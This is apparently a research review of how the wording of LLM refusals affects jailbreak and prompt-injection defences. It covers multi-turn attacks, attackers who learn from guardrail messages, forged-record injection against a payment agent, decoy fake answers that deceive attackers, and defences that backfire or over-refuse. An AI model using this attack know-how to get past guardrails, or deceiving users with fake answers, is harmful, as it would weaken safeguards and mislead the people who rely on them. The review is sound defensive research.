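*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning version, in which the model starts each turn by looking for 11 signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a false claim of authority. It then makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is hostile, and rates each from 1 to 10. It uses these ratings to derive a risk score and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline before writing its reply. Like deliberative alignment, this method has the model reason before refusing, but it applies that reasoning to the whole conversation.

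The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on annotated attack conversations, ordinary conversations and harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, then refined it with reinforcement learning. In attack conversations, the trained model reported signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. By the seventh turn, it refused 76% of the time. In harmless conversations, it almost never reported manipulation.

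Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used only 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a rejected one. Their method gives more weight to the words in the safe reply that matter most for refusing. To find them, they compare the original model with a copy that has lost its refusal direction through directional ablation:

rⱼ = log P(word *j* | original) − log P(word *j* | ablated)

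Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁

A high r means that the original model is much more likely than the ablated one to write that word. G adds to each word's r a share of the scores of the words that follow. If the words in "I cannot help" have r scores of 0.1, 2 and 0.5, and λ is 0.5, their G scores are about 1.2, 2.3 and 0.5. "I" gets much more weight from G than from r because "cannot", which has a high r, comes next. Another part of the method makes the rejected reply, and likely alternatives to it, less probable.

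The teams both tested Llama-3.1-8B and shared three attacks. The table gives success rates before and after training.

| Measure | Reasoning about the conversation | Training on single requests |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% → 20.8% | 91.8% → 34.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% → 14.2% | 56.0% → 31.3% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% → 4.2% | 58.2% → 22.1% |
| Average of each team's seven attacks | 74.9% → 14.5% | 59.9% → 27.1% |
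| False refusals, XSTest | 7.2% → 6.4% | 5.5% → 17.2% |

The reasoning version did better in every row, but the comparison is uneven. Miah and colleagues trained on conversations from all three attacks, while Li and colleagues trained on none. The judges and test goals also differed, and Miah and colleagues counted any reply short of full compliance as a false refusal. On two attacks it wasn't trained on, the reasoning version still cut the attacks' success rates from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%.

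The difference in false refusals may have more to do with the training data than with reasoning. Miah and colleagues' training data included many harmless conversations, whereas Li and colleagues' examples all began with a harmful request. STAIR, an earlier defence that also reasons before answering, fully answered 53.1% of the harmless requests in Miah and colleagues' two test sets, while their own model fully answered 93.3%. None of the six defences they compared with their model was trained on the same conversations without the reasoning, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed.

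Li and colleagues could reduce false refusals to 12.15% with a different setting, but this raised average attack success to 31.32%. Their best value of λ, 0.5, corresponds to looking about two words ahead. At 0.9, or about ten words ahead, average attack success rose from 27.1% to 40.3%. So the useful signal seems to have been close to the refusal statement. This is weak evidence against long rationales, because the team changed only the weights on the words, not the replies.

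Some of the defences tested did worse than no defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, five of the seven raised the average attack success rate, by less than two percentage points. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven raised it, from 47.14% to between 54.68% and 59.40%. The defences included ordinary fine-tuning on the safe replies. Training a model to refuse single requests evidently doesn't guarantee that it will refuse when a user pursues the same goals over a conversation.

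The paper reports the same success rates for all seven multi-turn attacks on the original Qwen-3.5-27B as on the original Llama-3.1-8B, which looks like a copying error. The gains reported for Qwen are therefore unreliable, and similar errors could affect other rows.

### Making one refusal last

A system can also record a refusal without relying on its text. *THRD* (Ma, Xu et al., 2026) describes a defence that scores the risk of each turn in light of the conversation so far. Once it refuses, it refuses every later message regardless of its content, so the user gains nothing by disputing a rationale.

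Attack success fell to between 0.2% and 4.0% across two models and two multi-turn attacks. False refusals on XSTest rose from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama-3-8B. SAGE, a defence that checks each turn separately, wrongly refused 61.2% and 99.6% of the same questions and still let through more than 80% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen.

XSTest consists of single questions, so it can't measure the main harm of a permanent refusal. If each refusal ends the conversation and a system has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing each harmless message, it will wrongly end about 18% of ten-message conversations. An explanation would at least help the user see what went wrong and start again. It wouldn't weaken the defence within that conversation, because the system ignores any reply.

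### Safe completion

In safe completion, a model gives the safe part of an answer instead of choosing between a terse and a reasoned refusal. This is closer to partial compliance than to a reasoned refusal. For example, a model asked how a household chemical poisons people might describe the symptoms and first aid but leave out the harmful amounts.

OpenAI describes its version in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). As in deliberative alignment, OpenAI first uses supervised training on policy reasoning. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly by pointing to a safer alternative. The model has to judge whether its own output would be safe instead of whether the user's intent is good. Besides the gains in helpfulness and the milder mistakes already mentioned, OpenAI reports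 that GPT-5 was safer than the earlier o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The two models differ in other ways, so this training isn't the only possible cause, but OpenAI also reports gains in controlled experiments.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It keeps the refusal and steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

The main objection to safe completion is that an attacker can pretend to have a good reason for asking. A model that looks for a permissible answer then gives the attacker something to build on, which an outright refusal would not. Such false claims do work on current models. In Young's tests, presenting a request as ethics research succeeded on the first message 68% of the time.

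OpenAI's focus on outputs partly answers this objection. If the model would give the same safe information to anyone, an attacker gains nothing extra from a false story. The defence fails if the story changes what the model considers safe, or if several individually safe answers add up to a dangerous one. The second problem is specific to long conversations, since a check on each reply separately could pass every one.

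Parts of the multi-turn defences could help here. Ma and colleagues' system checks whether a reply it has already given might assist later harm and, if so, raises the risk score for the next turn. Miah and colleagues' cautious option lets the model discuss a subject within limits while tracking where the questions are heading. Neither has been tested on a model trained for safe completion. A fair test would run the same multi-turn attacks, with the same number of tries, on two copies of a model that differ only in whether they refuse or give the safe part of the answer.

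## Does an explanation tell an attacker what to try next?

An explanation can help an attacker choose what to try next, at least when a guardrail writes it. In the most direct test so far, an attacker who read the guardrail's messages succeeded in 39.3% of scenarios when the messages gave reasons, and in 30.3% when the message was always the same. Training the guardrail against such an attacker removed almost all of the difference. But attackers can learn from a fixed message too, and many successful attacks need no feedback.

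### What a refusal reveals

Any refusal reveals that an attempt failed. An explanation may also reveal which condition it failed, and so what to change. Suppose a payment system blocks transfers above a secret limit, which could be any whole number of euros up to 1,000. A message that states the limit reveals it immediately. A fixed notice only slows the attacker down. It reveals only that an amount was too high, but the attacker can halve the remaining range with each attempt and find the limit in about ten attempts, because log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.

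Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, describe iterative attackers in similar terms. The attacker has beliefs q about unknown features of the system, Ξ, such as which filters it uses. After an attempt a, the attacker observes a signal Z and updates those beliefs:

q_new(Ξ) ∝ q_old(Ξ) × P(Z | Ξ, a)

The attacker then picks the attempt that maximises

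P(success | a) + λ I(Ξ; Z | a)

where I is the information the attacker expects to gain about Ξ, and λ is the weight they give to it. An attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making if the refusal is informative.

If the wording of a refusal never depends on Ξ, an attacker learns nothing from it beyond the fact that the system refused. Differences in length, formatting or response time can still reveal information, so a silent refusal must be uniform in those respects too. Limiting the number of attempts also limits how much an attacker can learn in total. Dutta and colleagues offer this as a theoretical model and did not test it on real attacks.

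*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives some idea of how well a fixed notice works in practice. It tested an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, on web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. A guardrail checked each page and replaced any suspicious one with a notice that it had blocked the page. The guardrail caught 94.53% of the original malicious pages, but the attacker could then revise them. After eight attempts, the attack had succeeded on 60.35% of tasks with the guardrail and 78.91% without it. After 64 attempts, the figures were 84.18% and 93.55%. The study did not test a notice with an explanation.

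Knowing a rule helps an attacker only if they can find a way to satisfy it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) gave attacker models increasing amounts of information about a guardrail, up to the exact list of purposes it allowed. When the most capable attacker had that list, the guardrail still blocked more than 85% of its attacks, compared with at least 90% in the other conditions. The attacker models refused to write attacks 17% to 71% of the time on the first turn, so an attacker that refused less often might have done better. Showing a model's reasoning can also give attackers hints, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025).

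### Three messages about one rent payment

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that check each action an agent proposes. When a guardrail rejects an action, the agent needs a message explaining what to correct. An attacker who can see the agent's activity reads that message too.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read a notice from their landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but an attacker has added a line that gives a new bank account. The agent proposes to change both the amount and the account, and the guardrail rejects the change.

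| Message | Content | What the agent does | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The request can't go ahead in its present form | Gives up on the rent change | Learns only that the attempt failed |
| Explanatory | The new account appears only in the notice, and the rules require it in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | Forges a second record and receives the rent |
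| Request-grounded | The last rent payment was €1,100 to the old account, and the user asked to change the amount, not the account | Pays €1,200 to the old account | Finds no condition that a false claim could meet |

The last two messages both explain the rejection. The explanatory message names a rule that the attacker can satisfy with forged evidence. The request-grounded message compares the proposed action with what the user asked for, and forged records don't help because the guardrail has its own copy of the request, which the attacker can't alter.

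Man and colleagues ran a version of this scenario five times with a guardrail that returned a fixed message and five times with their trained guardrail. Both guardrails rejected a payment change in every run. The agent completed the legitimate rent increase in four of the five runs with the trained guardrail and in none with the fixed message. In the run they print, the agent had confused the rent with a music subscription, and the trained guardrail's message identified the correct payment.

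Attackers do adapt to request-grounded messages. In another scenario, a user asked about flights and car hire, and an attacker tried to add an event to the user's calendar. The guardrail replied that the original request did not include calendar events. The attacker then presented the event as a new request and changed its time. This also failed, because the new request had not come through the channel that the guardrail trusts. The message influenced the attacker's next attempt but did not make it more likely to work.

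### Training against an attacker who reads the messages

FORK trains written instructions rather than the guardrail model's weights. It uses 65 pairs of tasks, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful goal in the same setting. The attacker gets five tries at each harmful goal and reads every message from its earlier tries. A program checks what changed, such as whether money moved. A language model then compares the successes and failures and revises the guardrail's two sets of instructions, one for deciding whether to block an action and one for writing the message. The attacker improves its own instructions in the same way. Each round can bring back opponents from earlier rounds so that the guardrail doesn't become weak against old attacks while learning to stop new ones.

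One instruction from this training covers confidential lists, such as a list of approved payment destinations. The guardrail may say that the requested destination is not approved, but it should not confirm or deny any others, because a long series of individually harmless denials would reveal which destinations are on the list.

Man and colleagues tested the result on 474 scenarios with a genuine user and a separate attacker. The attacker could alter the user's messages to the agent and the results of the agent's tools. An attack on a scenario counted as successful if any of five tries worked. They also used AgentDojo, a test set with fixed attacks that don't change in response to the guardrail's messages. In this comparison, the guardrail was Qwen3-32B and the agent was Qwen3-Next-80B.

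| Guardrail | Attack success, adaptive attacker | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed, no attacker | Attack success, fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% | 32.7% |
| Untrained, fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% | 1.2% |
| Untrained, explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% | 2.7% |
| Trained against an attacker who reads the messages | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% | 1.1% |
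| Trained with the messages hidden from the attacker | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% | 3.2% |
| Trained against an attacker who never improves | 35.8% | 64.2% | 74.0% | 2.1% |
| Trained against only the latest opponent | 36.2% | 67.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% |

Explanations written under the hand-written rules raised attack success by 9.0 percentage points, or about 43 of the 474 scenarios, while the agent completed only 1.5 points more of the legitimate tasks under attack. These explanations were already cautious, because the rules forbade the guardrail to reveal its thresholds, its lists or any condition for approval, or to suggest anything that a person could satisfy just by claiming it. Careless explanations might raise attack success further.

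Training against an attacker who read the messages brought attack success down to 31.1%, which is 0.8 points, or about four scenarios, higher than with the fixed message. The agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks was also higher than with the fixed message, by 9.8 points under attack and 7.0 points when there was no attacker.

On the fixed attacks, explanations under the hand-written rules raised attack success by only 1.5 points, from 1.2% to 2.7%. Man and colleagues conclude that explanations mainly help attackers who read them. But attack success more than doubled here, while for the adaptive attacker it rose by less than a third. Fixed attacks can't adapt to an explanation, so unless this increase is chance, explanations must also weaken the defence in some other way. The agent also reads them, and might keep rewording a harmful action until the guardrail accepts it. Or having to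 write an explanation might change the guardrail's decisions. The comparison lacks a useful control, in which the agent sees the explanations but the adaptive attacker doesn't see them during the test.

Hiding the messages from the attacker during training left attack success at 39.5%, no better than with the hand-written rules. This suggests that the guardrail learned to write safer messages by seeing which ones the attacker exploited. But Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck may have affected the 31.1% figure and the differences between trained versions. Training luck can't explain the 9-point gap between the fixed message and the hand-written rules, because neither guardrail was trained, but that gap comes from a single pairing of guardrail and agent.

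The guardrail's messages are also only a small part of what makes an adaptive attacker dangerous. With no guardrail, and so no messages to read, the fixed attacks succeeded against two stronger agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only 0.1% to 0.2% of the time. The adaptive attacker could see what the agent did, rewrite the user's messages and try five times, and it succeeded against them in 66.3% and 73.9% of scenarios, respectively.

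### What the message contributes

Man and colleagues added the two sets of learned instructions one at a time to separate the effect of better messages from the effect of better decisions. They kept the same agent but switched the guardrail to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Measure | Untrained decisions, fixed message | Trained decisions, fixed message | Trained decisions, trained messages |
|---|---|---|---|
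| Attack success | 22.8% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| Legitimate tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 60.1% | 86.1% |
| Attempts that recovered after a rejection | 38.5% | 58.1% | 79.2% |
| Tool calls per completed task | 24.7 | 25.8 | 19.0 |

The last two columns use the same instructions for decisions, so the difference between them comes from the message. Good messages raised the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks by 26.0 points without making the attacker more successful. Improving the decisions while keeping the message fixed slightly reduced the number of completed tasks, which Man and colleagues attribute to the agent not knowing what to correct.

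However, the messages added almost nothing to security. Attack success against this agent was 95.0% without a guardrail and 22.8% with the untrained guardrail and its fixed message. All the training together lowered it by only another 0.7 points, so most of the protection came from having a capable model check each action. Without a result for Sonnet 4.5 writing explanations under the hand-written rules alone, it is unclear whether a stronger guardrail would have avoided the 9-point loss without training.

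### A guardrail's message is not a learned refusal

FORK's results concern explanations that an attacker can read, not those that a model learns from. The guardrail's weights never change, and it is prompted to decide before writing the message, so a developer can rewrite the messages without changing the rules for decisions. Retraining a model on differently worded refusals can change its decisions too, as Kim and Kim's experiments showed. The 9-point disadvantage is therefore no argument against putting rationales in the training data, since users need never see them.

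Another difference is that the user in FORK's main tests is genuine, so the guardrail can explain a rejection by referring to the user's legitimate request. It has no such trusted request in an ordinary jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Man and colleagues tested this situation on another 203 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 14.7% to 34.6% of these scenarios with FORK and in 40.6% to 73.1% with three other guardrails, depending on the agent and the guardrail model. But they did not compare message styles there, so it is still unknown how much explaining a refusal helps a hostile chatbot user.

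### Misleading the attacker

Some researchers think even a plain refusal gives an attacker too much information. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a defence reliably refuses bad attempts, the attacker can reliably tell which attempts to abandon. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) says that iterative attacks use each response to guide the next prompt, and that existing defences do nothing to disrupt this cycle.

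Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from an experiment in their appendix, which ran PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, against a filter that checks each request. The table shows the share of successful attacks that had worked by each step.

| Step | Successes so far | New successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 14% |
| 3 | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 44% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |

The table leaves out the attacks that failed, so the final 100% doesn't mean that every attack got past the filter. Nearly two thirds of the successes came at the last two steps, which suggests that the later prompts were probably better than the earlier ones. If each new prompt had the same chance of success as the last, the number of new successes would fall from step to step, because fewer goals would remain. Goals of unequal difficulty would make the fall steeper, because attacks would achieve the easier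 ones first.

This doesn't show that the refusals made them better. The attacking model might write more elaborate prompts over time, whatever the target replies. The experiment has no control in which the attacker gets the same number of steps but can't see the replies. It also doesn't compare terse refusals with reasoned ones.

The proposed defence, called ProAct, replaces refusals with fake answers. When the protected model refuses a request, one model summarises the topic in a few words, and another uses the summary to write a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. For example, the reply might present a meaningless string of symbols as encoded instructions. A third model judges whether the reply looks harmful, and the system keeps revising it until that judge is fooled or a limit runs out. The aim is to find replies r that maximise

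S_attacker(r) × (1 − S_true(r))

where S_attacker is 1 if the attacker's judge counts the reply as harmful, and S_true is 1 if it really is. The product is 1 only for a harmless reply that fools the attacker, whose software then stops trying.

The team tested ProAct on six models with four automated attacks. The table gives the success rates of PAIR and X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, on JailbreakBench with and without the defence.

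| Model | PAIR | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% → 0% | 98% → 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% → 0% | 79% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% → 1% | 99% → 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% → 0% | 76% → 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45% → 1% | 94% → 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% → 0% | 37% → 18% |

ProAct nearly eliminated PAIR's successes, but X-Teaming still succeeded more than half the time on three of the six models. The defence only acts after the model refuses, so it can't stop a request the model accepts straight away. It worked better alongside a filter on the model's outputs, which gave it more chances to act. With the filter alone, X-Teaming succeeded on 8% to 26% of requests across four test sets, and adding ProAct cut this to between 0% and 2%.

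These gains are not good evidence that attackers learn anything from refusals. ProAct works mainly by making the attacker stop early. Zhao and colleagues attribute an average of 69% of the successful defences on one test set to the attacker's judge accepting a fake answer. Cutting an attack short would reduce its success even if every prompt were an independent guess, because the attacker would get fewer tries.

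The attackers were also easy to fool. Their judge was GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that ProAct used to check its fakes. GPT-5, a stronger judge, mistook the fakes for real answers almost as often, rating a sample of them 4.52 out of 5 for compliance. But none of the four attacks accounted for fake answers. A person who tried to use a fake answer would soon find it worthless, and an attacker who knew about the defence could keep going after an apparent success.

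The main objection to ProAct is that it deceives people whose requests the model has refused by mistake. They may believe the fake answer or waste time trying to decode it, whereas after even a terse refusal they would know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If they asked a harmless question about a dangerous-sounding subject, the reply would also look like harmful content they never asked for.

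Zhao and colleagues say that ProAct does not reduce usefulness, but they tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions about things like format and word count. A model has little reason to refuse those, so ProAct would rarely activate. The researchers did not use a test of false refusals such as XSTest. Real products also block legitimate work on purpose. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic expects to block some everyday work by security professionals, because attackers do the same things. With ProAct, those professionals could receive fake instructions during a real security test.

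Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, by contrast, allow a terse refusal but not a fake answer. Under a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about the fact that it isn't helping.

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a defence similar to ProAct, in which a separate "bait model" writes vague decoy answers and follow-up questions to draw out a suspected attacker. Kaneko and colleagues try to disrupt iterative attacks without deception. Their system rejects harmful prompts openly but updates its defence with each new prompt, so what the attacker learned from the last refusal may no longer apply. They report that it significantly outperformed five existing defences against five iterative attacks on three models.

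### Many attacks succeed before there is much to learn

If refusals were the attacker's main source of help, successes should build up over several steps, as they did in the ProAct appendix. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern on much newer models. The study ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful goals. One attack, TAP, branches prompts into variations and keeps the most promising ones. Its first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, a little over half in each case. In the standard form of this attack, the attacker writes the first prompts before the target has replied, so the text of a refusal could not have contributed to those successes.

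However, Franco limited TAP to three steps. With the same limit, the ProAct experiment would have missed nearly two thirds of its successes. PAIR is a better test because it could run for up to 12 rounds, and its successes against Opus 4.8 were still concentrated in the first two. This agrees with *MT-JailBench*, where revising prompts after a failure brought only moderate gains. Simply retrying would also concentrate successes in the early rounds when some goals are easier than others.

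Franco also tested a persuasion attack that rewords each request once and uses no feedback from the target.

| Target | One persuasive prompt, no feedback | Three-step search with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

On Fable 5.1, the attack without feedback did almost as well as the search. On the other two models, the search did much better, but it also tried many more prompts, so feedback may explain only part of its advantage. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so comparisons with the other two are less certain.

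The models also differed in how often they returned nothing. Across these two attacks, Fable 5 gave an empty response to 43.9% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 23.6% and Opus 4.8 to 9.0%. An empty response gives an attacker very little to work with, but Fable 5's frequent empty responses apparently didn't make the search less effective on the attempts it did answer. Counting only the attempts that drew a reply, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Comparing different models is a weak test, but Fable 5's advantage under search seems to come from declining more often, not from giving the attacker less to read.

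## When have defences made models more willing to answer harmful requests?

Defences can backfire even when no attacker is learning from them, but most of the reported cases are small enough to be chance. In a comparison of eleven defences on six open models, 22 of 65 results were worse than having no defence. Only five of those 22 exceed ordinary sampling error. Four come from defences that reword the user's request, and the fifth comes from a long prompt that puts safety first.

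### Three defences written into the prompt

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on models with up to about 16 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Three of the defences are especially relevant to the wording of refusals because they put a refusal, or an instruction to refuse, into the prompt.

The example-refusal defence comes from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). Like the examples that Xue and colleagues used against prefilling, it shows the model harmful requests being refused before the user's request appears in the prompt. The version reproduced in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) uses a reasoned refusal, in which the assistant apologises, declines, and explains that the act is illegal and could cause serious harm. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the defence added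 only about 50 tokens, roughly the length of one such exchange.

A safety reminder adds an instruction before the request and another after it. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), both instructions state that the model should be responsible and "should not generate harmful or misleading content".

The safety-first prompt is much longer, at about 740 to 850 tokens. A version in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) tells the model to put safety above helpfulness, then gives an example of a harmless request being answered and one of a harmful request being refused. Each example reply starts with written "internal thoughts" about safety, and the model must start its own replies the same way.

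The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model accepted. Gemma does not support system prompts, so it has no result for the reminder.

| Defence | DeepSeek | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 28.0 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
| Example refusals | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 15.6 |
| Safety reminder | 21.0 | – | 3.0 | 27.8 | 33.5 | 18.5 |
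| Safety-first prompt | 7.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 18.6 |

Each of the three defences did worse than no defence on three models. The safety-first prompt more than tripled Llama's acceptance rate but cut Phi's by three quarters.

These harmful requests come from XSTest and contain no jailbreak, so the figures are not attack success rates. A defence designed for jailbreaks might look better against one. The figures count every reply that GPT-4o-mini judged not to reject the request, even if the reply wouldn't help anyone do harm, so a confused answer could count as acceptance.

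### Which reversals could be chance?

The sampling error depends on the number of prompts, which the paper seems to misstate. It gives 250 unsafe prompts and 200 safe ones, but XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe. The paper's results fit XSTest's actual counts. Llama's 7.5% is exactly 15 of 200, whereas 7.5% of 250 would be 18.75 prompts. The percentages that aren't multiples of 0.5 fit 200 prompts with one or a few replies missing. For example, 25.63% is 51 of 199. The false refusal rates on XSTest mostly move in steps of 0.4 points, which is one prompt out of 250 safe ones.

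With n = 200, a standard test of whether a defence changed the acceptance rate is

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

where p₀ is the rate without the defence and p₁ the rate with it. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about 5% of the time if the defence had no effect. These are the six reversals with the highest z.

| Defence | Model | Accepted before | Accepted after | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
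| Self-paraphrase | Llama | 7.5% | 31.5% | 6.4 |
| Safety-first prompt | Llama | 7.5% | 25.6% | 5.0 |
| Retokenisation | DeepSeek | 18.1% | 33.2% | 3.5 |
| Retokenisation | Llama | 7.5% | 16.5% | 2.8 |
| Self-paraphrase | Gemma | 11.1% | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| Example refusals | Mistral | 28.0% | 35.0% | 1.5 |

In self-paraphrase, the model rewrites the request before answering it. Retokenisation breaks the request's words into unusual fragments.

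The rise on Mistral could easily be due to chance. It is 7 points with a standard error of 4.6, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 16. A study would need about 690 prompts per condition to detect a true 7-point rise four times out of five, assuming independent samples.

With 65 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two increases with a z above 1.96. A strict correction for the number of comparisons raises the threshold to about 3.4. Only the top three increases pass it, and retokenisation on DeepSeek only just does. Of the 42 results that were better than no defence, 14 have a z below −1.96, so clear improvements were more common than clear reversals.

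The test treats the two sets of replies as independent, although both answer the same prompts. Comparing verdicts prompt by prompt would be more sensitive. Mistral accepted 56 requests without the example refusals and 70 with them. That rise would probably be real if 27 verdicts had changed to acceptance and 13 to refusal, but it could still be chance if 47 had changed to acceptance and 33 to refusal. Zhang and colleagues report only the totals, so it remains unclear whether the rise is real.

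### Conflicting instructions or a confused model

Zhang and colleagues did not test why any defence backfired. One possible cause is that a safety instruction competes with the model's other instructions. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests this explanation for a defence that backfired on a task other than refusal. The study told models to check facts against the context when the context itself contained false claims. Six of seven models became more likely to adopt the claims, and Mistral's error rate rose from 30.3% to 71.2%. The study's explanation is that the models had no means of carrying out the instruction, but it did not test this either.

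In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 81% to 8% with the safety-first prompt and Qwen's from 80% to 2%, while Mistral's fell only from 55% to 48%. With the same prompt, Llama accepted more harmful requests, Qwen slightly more and Mistral fewer. The long prompt may have disrupted Llama's replies in general, including its refusals, though some of the arithmetic loss could come from answers in a format that the scoring didn't expect.

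This pattern covers only three models, and the reminder doesn't fit it, since it lowered Llama's arithmetic score from 81% to 48% but also lowered its acceptance of harmful requests. Reading the replies counted as acceptances would show whether the safety-first prompt made Llama more harmful or just less coherent.

### Does mentioning a topic make it more likely?

An example refusal has to name something harmful, which might prime the model to write about it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested priming with forbidden words instead of harmful requests. He gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Over 40,000 replies, the chance that the model used the word anyway was about

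σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

where P₀ is the word's probability without the ban and σ is the logistic function. This gives about 5% for a word the model was unlikely to use and 45% for one it was almost certain to use.

Priming, in which the ban itself makes the word more likely, occurred in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes. In most failures, the ban didn't lower the word's probability enough. Priming therefore explains only a minority of failures, at least for this model and task. It may matter even less for example refusals, which usually name a different act from the one the user is asking about.

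### Rewording that hides the harm

Self-paraphrase and retokenisation account for nine of the 22 reversals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing often preserves the harmful intent. That would explain why paraphrasing doesn't help, but not why Llama accepted four times as many requests. For acceptance to rise, the new wording would have to make the harm harder to recognise or otherwise make the model less likely to refuse.

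*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) describes a case in which rewording hid the harm in a request. After retokenisation, a small model misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant, harmless reply. A judge looking for harmful content would count this as a success for the defence, but one looking for a refusal could count it as acceptance. The study judged harmfulness and found retokenisation among the most effective defences. Some of retokenisation's apparent failures in Zhang and colleagues' test may therefore be cases where the model misunderstood the request.

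Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, also say that hidden harm limits what rewording can achieve. They tested defences on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. Reminders and example refusals increased refusals of harmful requests in every test. But when the larger model analysed the user's intention first, refusals fell from 30% to 26% on one of the two test sets. Neither study compared how well a model recognised the same request before and after rewording, so neither isolated the effect of hidden harm.

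### Example refusals added to a safety prompt

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest controlled case of refusals weakening a defence. They combined 520 harmful requests with six kinds of jailbreak and tested a prompt that described safe answering as the model's task. They then added either three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests. The refusal they print gives the reason that hacking an account is illegal and violates its owner's privacy.

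The table gives attack success rates, calculated from the safe rates they report.

| Model | No defence | Task prompt | With harmless examples | With example refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 21.0% | 3.5% | 24.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 48.0% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| Pangu-7B | 15.7% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 7.2% |

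Adding refusals to the task prompt raised attack success on four of the five models. All four increases are larger than chance would explain, even if the six versions of each request count as a single observation. But attacks still succeeded less often on every model with the prompt and refusals than with no defence, so the refusals cancelled only part of the prompt's benefit.

The harmless examples did more damage on Qwen-7B and Llama-2-7B, raising attack success above its level with no defence. Mentioning harmful topics can't be the cause there. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the extra text draws the model's attention away from the task instruction, but they did not measure attention. Added text alone doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-8B, since harmless examples made it safer and refusals made it less safe.

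The result also depended on the prompt. With a prompt that described the model's role as a safe assistant, adding refusals lowered attack success on three models, including Qwen-7B, where it fell from 5.4% to 0.9%. But adding refusals raised attack success on Qwen3-8B from 1.2% to 3.1%, and from 9.2% to 22.4% when reasoning was on. Wang and colleagues tested only one wording of each prompt, so the difference may not hold for role and task prompts in general. Across all four benchmarks, adding refusals lowered the safe rate by an average of 4.0 points with the task prompt and 0.9 points with the role prompt, though the effect varied widely. They did not test the same examples without the reasons, so it is unknown how much the reasons contributed.

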